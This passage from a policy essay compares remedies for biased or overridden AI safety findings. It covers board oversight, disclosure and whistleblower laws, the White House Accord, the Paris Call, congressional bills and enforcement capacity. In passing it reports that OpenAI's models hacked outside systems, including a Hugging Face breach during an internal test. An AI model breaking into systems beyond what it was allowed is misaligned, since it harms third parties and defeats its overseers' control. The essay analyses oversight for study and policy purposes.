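| Embedded evaluators | Compare the company's reports with its internal evidence | See how managers responded to a warning |
| Board with power over releases | Can order independent tests | Can stop the release |
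| Disclosure duties | Show that a planned test has no published result | Show that the company crossed its own threshold |
| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff expose an altered study | Lets staff expose an override |

Meta's August 2026 settlement combines several of these functions. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion and to change how Instagram and Facebook treat teenagers. The company denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. About a week earlier, former employee Arturo Béjar had testified that Meta's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety, according to *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (Ruwitch, 2026).

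Under the settlement, an independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. This goes beyond outside access, because Meta must produce a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds. But the auditor's other recommendations are not binding, and the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents and researchers may never see the data.

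The fall in pollution in the Gujarat experiment suggests that better evidence can also change behaviour without giving the checker any new power. This qualifies the premise that more evidence does little when decision-makers already have the facts, because a public warning can alert regulators, customers and courts even where a second private warning may change nothing.

Disclosure also depends partly on remedies for bias, because a disclosure duty can pass biased findings on to the public with a regulator's apparent approval. KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, compared what Meta and TikTok reported about risk under the EU's Digital Services Act with internal documents from US lawsuits, and found a consistent gap between the companies' public safety claims and their own data. Litigation exposed the gap by forcing the companies to produce the documents.

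Boards have the same weakness. According to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, the inquiry into the allegations behind Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal produced no written report. A director who joined OpenAI's board later would have had to rely on other people's accounts of its findings.

The best defence of the matching argument is that each remedy is usually weaker when used against the other failure. An embedded evaluator who sees an override can publish it but cannot reverse it. A whistleblower can expose an altered study only if someone inside the company knows the true result, and flaws in a test's design may go unnoticed. A board can order an independent test, but directors who have read only reassuring reports have little reason to ask for one.

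### Exaggerated dangers

The commercial pressures discussed so far all encourage companies to hide danger, but a company might also profit from exaggerating it. A warning that a model is dangerously capable advertises the model's abilities, and could persuade legislators to adopt rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. eWeek reports that David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Outside evaluators can have a similar bias, since people who fear AI are more likely to choose a career in testing it, and donors may give more when the danger seems greater.

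In eWeek's report of his accusation, Sacks does not identify any finding that Anthropic exaggerated. METR's review of the company's risk reports suggests the opposite, since the public version was more reassuring than the private one. Saunders notes that Anthropic has also published unflattering results, such as that junior engineers who used its coding tool finished tasks little faster and understood their work less. He regards this openness as partly a commercial strategy, but those results do not make the product look powerful.

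Independent replication corrects findings that overstate risk as well as findings that understate it. A team that repeats an alarming test with new prompts may find that the original result was due to chance, or that the original researchers counted harmless answers as dangerous. Whistleblowing mostly brings out warnings, because an employee who thinks a colleague is too worried has little reason to risk their career by telling a regulator. SB 53 gives such an employee some protection in principle, because its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk could cover deliberate exaggeration.

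False alarms also affect the case for making companies heed warnings more often. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 planned releases are dangerous, that 90% of the dangerous releases produce a warning (d = 0.9), and that 10% of the 900 safe ones produce a false alarm. That gives 90 true warnings and 90 false ones. If decision-makers heed 30% of each, they stop 27 dangerous releases and 27 safe ones. If they heed 60%, they stop 54 of each. Replication that cleared half of the false alarms would then cut safe releases stopped from 54 to 27, without letting any more dangerous ones through.

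The imbalance in whistleblowing is arguably useful. Companies have money and staff to rebut an exaggerated warning, while a suppressed one may have only one employee to defend it. Stopping a safe release may also do far less harm than allowing a catastrophe. These points justify protecting employees who turn out to be wrong, but a regulator should still test a warning before relying on it.

### The part of the argument that survives

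The distinction between biased and overridden findings still helps diagnose cases as different as Vioxx and Challenger. But some failures fit neither category, especially when a company avoids asking a question or hires people who already agree with it.

Some remedies can help with both failures. Whistleblowers may be the only people who can reveal that a company buried a study, and outside evaluators can discover overrides as well as errors. Still, replicators, evaluators and whistleblowers can supply evidence, but someone with authority over the company must act on it. Even a board or regulator with that authority cannot act on a danger that the company has avoided measuring.

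The advice to improve the smaller factor first also holds, provided that someone then checks whether the other factor has fallen. For instance, after strengthening a company's board, a regulator could ask embedded evaluators to count the safety studies that managers had cancelled and the questions that lawyers had removed.

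## Which remedies current policy emphasizes

Binding law on frontier AI relies mainly on disclosure and whistleblower protection. Outside checks are mostly voluntary, and companies keep most of the control over their own releases. The table compares three state laws and the EU's rules with two voluntary texts from autumn 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It follows these rules:

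- A remedy is required if a law imposes it and a public authority or a court can enforce it. A year shows when a future duty begins.
- A remedy is voluntary if companies can decline it without a penalty.
- A duty to describe a practice is not a duty to adopt it. Under SB 53, for example, developers must describe their internal governance, but they can organize their boards as they like.
- Replication means that outsiders repeat a developer's own test. New tests by outsiders count as outside access.
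- General whistleblower laws count, because they also protect people who work for AI companies.

| Text | Replication | Outside access | Board structure | Disclosure | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required: Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation | Required: employees can sue, $10,000 civil penalty |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required from 2027: Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Required by general state law: employees can sue, civil penalty up to $10,000 |
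| SB 315 (Illinois) | Absent | Required from 2028: state authorities | Absent | Required from 2027: state authorities | Required by general state law: employees can sue |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Absent | Required if the European Commission demands it: up to 3% of revenue or €15 million. Voluntary for independent evaluators | Voluntary | Required: European Commission, same fines | Required by the 2019 directive: national authorities and courts, penalties vary |
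| White House Accord | Absent | Voluntary | Voluntary | Absent | Absent |
| Paris Call | Absent | Voluntary | Absent | Voluntary | Absent |

None of the six provides for replication. Signatories of the EU code agree to make their evaluations reproducible, but the code doesn't require anyone to reproduce them. Under SB 53, planning began for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could let university researchers run large tests, though it depends on funding from the legislature.

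Under the matching argument, disclosure and whistleblower protection are remedies for overridden findings, so legislators have done more about overrides than about bias, at least on paper. But they have chosen the remedies that expose an override rather than the one that gives the decision to someone else. And no US state will require independent checks of the evidence developers disclose until Illinois's audits begin in 2028.

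The EU is an exception on both counts. The Commission can already demand access to a model and evaluate it. Article 93 of the AI Act also lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, so the developer does not have sole control over the final decision. In the United States, the nearest equivalent covers only OpenAI, whose safety committee can halt a release under conditions two attorneys general set in 2025.

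### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the Accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, all AI developers, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

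webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agrees to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not hack into or enter other systems in unintended ways.
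2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of checkers. It oversees their work and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

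The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that governments might eventually turn the four layers into law.

The Accord covers more of the path from evidence to decision than any of the three state laws. Its third layer addresses biased findings and its fourth addresses overridden ones. But the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The text sets no deadline, and nobody is responsible for checking whether companies keep their promises.

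The wording leaves other gaps. Companies "partner with" an auditor, so they can choose and pay their own, an arrangement that biased Gujarat's pollution audits. The auditor's report goes to the board, not to the public. The committee must see that problems get fixed, but the text does not say that the committee can delay a release.

The committee's independence is also uncertain at a company with a controlling shareholder. Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so committee members who opposed him could lose their seats at the next election of directors.

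The promises may have some indirect legal force. A company that falsely tells customers it has these controls could be sued for deception. California's case against OpenAI already rests partly on what the company told the public about its safeguards.

Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, described the Accord as a start that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Amodei, another signatory, called it only a start, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

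Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report from the same day, which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The fourth layer should prevent this kind of failure. But OpenAI had a board-level safety committee throughout that period, so having one was evidently not enough. A committee's effectiveness depends on whether the warnings reach it and what it can do about them.

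Before signing the Accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to admit embedded evaluators, so their agreements with METR and others in October and November are weak evidence that the Accord changed anything. A new outside auditor at Google, xAI or Nvidia would be better evidence.

### The Paris Call

France launched a similar voluntary text on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The article mentions no commitments on boards or whistleblowers.

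The phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when to admit testers. The promise to share alerts is more useful, since the Accord includes no such promise, but an alert sent to other companies and governments may never reach the public.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Meta had also refused to sign the EU code in 2025, so of the three voluntary texts it has accepted only the Accord, the one without disclosure commitments.

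### Federal bills and state laws

Congress has considered several bills that would go further than the Accord. None had become law by early December 2026, and all will lapse when the session ends on 3 January.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Senators Hawley and Blumenthal) | Developers must give information to the Department of Energy before deploying advanced AI | Introduced in 2025, no vote |
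| Secure AI Development Act (Senator Warner) | Government tests of frontier models before deployment, voluntary incident reports | Announced in July 2026 |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Senator Warner) | Mandatory review of advanced models | Blocked in the Senate on 29 September 2026 |
| Draft by Senators Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | Duty to design against catastrophic risks, government power to block releases | Talks stalled in September 2026 |
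| Great American AI Act (Representatives Obernolte and Trahan) | Audits of four leading developers twice a year | Draft released in June 2026 |

Most of these bills concern outside checks, where state law is weakest. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) describes the testing in Warner's July bill as mandatory, though the bill's incident reporting would be voluntary. SB 53 does the opposite, requiring incident reports but not outside tests. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, supported by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would make deployment conditional on giving the government information. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that its sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation in September.

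Warner tried to pass his second bill on the day of the Accord by asking for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. The result is poor evidence of how many senators would have supported the bill in an ordinary vote.

It also does not show that Cruz opposes all binding rules. He was negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models and let companies challenge a block in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, takes these terms from a Reuters report that relied on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should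 have or who should run the safety tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

Federal AI rules may displace state ones. The Cruz draft would override state AI laws. The House draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, although Trahan is a Democrat.

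On outside access alone, the House draft could be an improvement, because its audits would be twice as frequent as Illinois's and might begin sooner. The draft would also write existing federal programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) notes in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. But if the freeze covered SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, the public could lose safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends largely on who would see the audits, since confidential audits would be a poor substitute for public reports.

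Earlier attempts to override state law have had little success in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft a federal framework that would override conflicting state laws. The Executive Office of the President's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is only a proposal. Because an executive order cannot repeal state laws, the administration needs Congress or the courts to override them.

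The administration has created one channel for outside access without Congress. Its order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), provides for classified benchmarks of AI models and is supported by a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems. The framework was confidential, and in September a coalition letter published by ARI (2026) urged Trump to release it. Keeping the details of a cyberattack test secret is reasonable, but secrecy is harder to justify for the rules of the review, because outsiders need them to tell whether a model that passed had faced a demanding test.

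### Enforcement capacity

A statutory duty has little effect if the enforcer lacks the staff to notice a breach. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It has begun to acquire expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, now works there. But *Trust but Verify*, published ten months after SB 53 took effect, still lists how to triage incident reports among the choices California must make.

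The suit against OpenAI shows that the state's Attorney General can investigate a large developer, but it followed months of publicity about the company's incidents. Finding an unpublicized breach of a safety framework would require staff who routinely compare frameworks with model reports and can recognize a misleading evaluation. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services could do this work, but its law has not yet taken effect.

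The European Commission has the most to enforce. In 2025 it said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but only one of the office's units specializes in AI safety. The other units handle the rest of the AI Act, as well as research and innovation.

Large fines can partly make up for a regulator's small staff. The maximum EU fine for a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion is $600 million. If the developer thought it had only a 1% chance of paying that, its expected fine would still be $6 million, six times the most California could win for one violation. California could pursue several violations together, but it would need to find and prove each one.

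Illinois will need auditors as well as officials. METR had access to Anthropic for about 11 weeks before it published its reports on one subject, the speed of AI research. If each subject took six people 11 weeks, and auditors had to cover five subjects a year at each of eight developers, the work would take 2,640 person-weeks, or about 57 full-time people working 46 weeks a year. METR had about 35 employees. Checking whether a company followed its own procedures should take less time, and accounting firms could supply some of the staff, but those staff would have to learn enough about AI to recognize when a developer's answer was incomplete.

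### The case for gathering evidence first

Some supporters of the current balance do not regard it as permanent. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. Legislators may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but a serious accident may happen first if they wait. Disclosure eases the dilemma because it imposes a relatively light burden and produces the evidence that legislators need for stricter rules.

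Two points support this argument. First, AI evaluators still lack settled standards, so a law that prescribed today's tests might soon require useless ones. Second, disclosure laws have not prevented tougher laws from following. Illinois adopted the general approach of California's SB 53 and added audits less than a year after California's governor signed SB 53.

Several contributors later joined organizations with a stake in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who served on the report's advisory group, joined OpenAI. Two other writers moved to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Conrad Stosz works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside assessors. The report discloses all of this and says that those who moved had completed their work first. These interests differ, since developers benefit from a light law and assessors benefit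 from demand for assessments. The argument should be judged by whether disclosure produces the right evidence.

Its record on that test is mixed. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, perhaps the most informative incident of the year. Legislators who wait for evidence need a definition of an incident that includes near misses. They also need some idea of what evidence would persuade them to act, or developers can always ask them to wait for more. *Trust but Verify* agrees that SB 53 should not be the last step and that California needs a stronger system for assessing models.

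### The case for self-policing and private governance

Trump and Sacks go further and treat the companies' own commitments as the main safeguard. Developers know their models best and can change a test in days, while legislators may need years to change a statute. The companies' leaders also have reasons to want effective controls, since customers may leave a developer whose models break into other companies' systems. A joint commitment reduces the fear that a careful company will lose business to a careless one. The Accord took effect without a vote in Congress, and unlike any state law in the table, it covers boards.

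Companies do sometimes accept a cost for safety. On the day of the Accord, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could make "confident safety decisions". But Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay did not remove the pressure to grow.

Self-policing works especially badly against decision capture, because the executives who face commercial pressure to release a model also decide whether to honour a voluntary promise. They are most likely to break it when keeping it would hurt the business most. A joint commitment does not solve this unless each company can see whether the others are complying.

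Private governance overseen by a government is a stronger proposal. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball suggests that governments authorize private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Specialist certifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature could, and the government could withdraw authorization from lenient certifiers.

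If developers can choose among certifiers, each certifier has a reason to be lenient. A private system could copy the features of Gujarat's reformed audits, such as random assignment and payment from a central pool, but the Accord has none of them. Protection from lawsuits would also remove one of the few pressures that now make companies disclose what they know.

### The case for a power to block releases

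The alternative is to give the government the final decision on dangerous models. Similarly, drug companies cannot sell a new medicine in the United States without the FDA's approval. Fining a company afterward makes little sense when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, and Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

A company's board may decide not to delay a model because it believes a delay would only help a rival. A government power also addresses this problem, because a regulator can hold every developer to the same limit. This remedy acts most directly on decision capture, because it works even if nobody inside the company wants to stop.

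Opponents can argue that regulators may be too cautious, because they get little blame for the benefits lost when they block a safe model but may be blamed for a disaster if they approve a dangerous one. Officials could also block a model to punish a company they dislike. The Senate draft would let companies challenge a block in court, which reduces that danger, but a challenge may take too long to help a company whose model becomes outdated in months.

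This power is also only as useful as the evidence behind it. The US Federal Aviation Administration could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it relied on biased information. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency's evaluators about the flight-control system later implicated in two crashes. The agency grounded the plane only after those crashes had killed hundreds of people, and then kept it grounded for 20 months.

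For AI, who runs the tests, which Senate negotiators dispute, may therefore matter as much as the power to block. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test and verify models, according to Stan. If developers ran the tests alone, officials would base their decisions on evidence that commercial interest can bias. If government experts ran them, the government would need enough staff to test every leading model without delaying safe releases for months.

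Even a well-informed regulator could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach by blocking a release, because OpenAI's models broke in during an internal test. Preventing that kind of harm requires rules on how companies train and test models before release. The EU code includes some such rules, but the reported terms of the Senate draft concern only releases.
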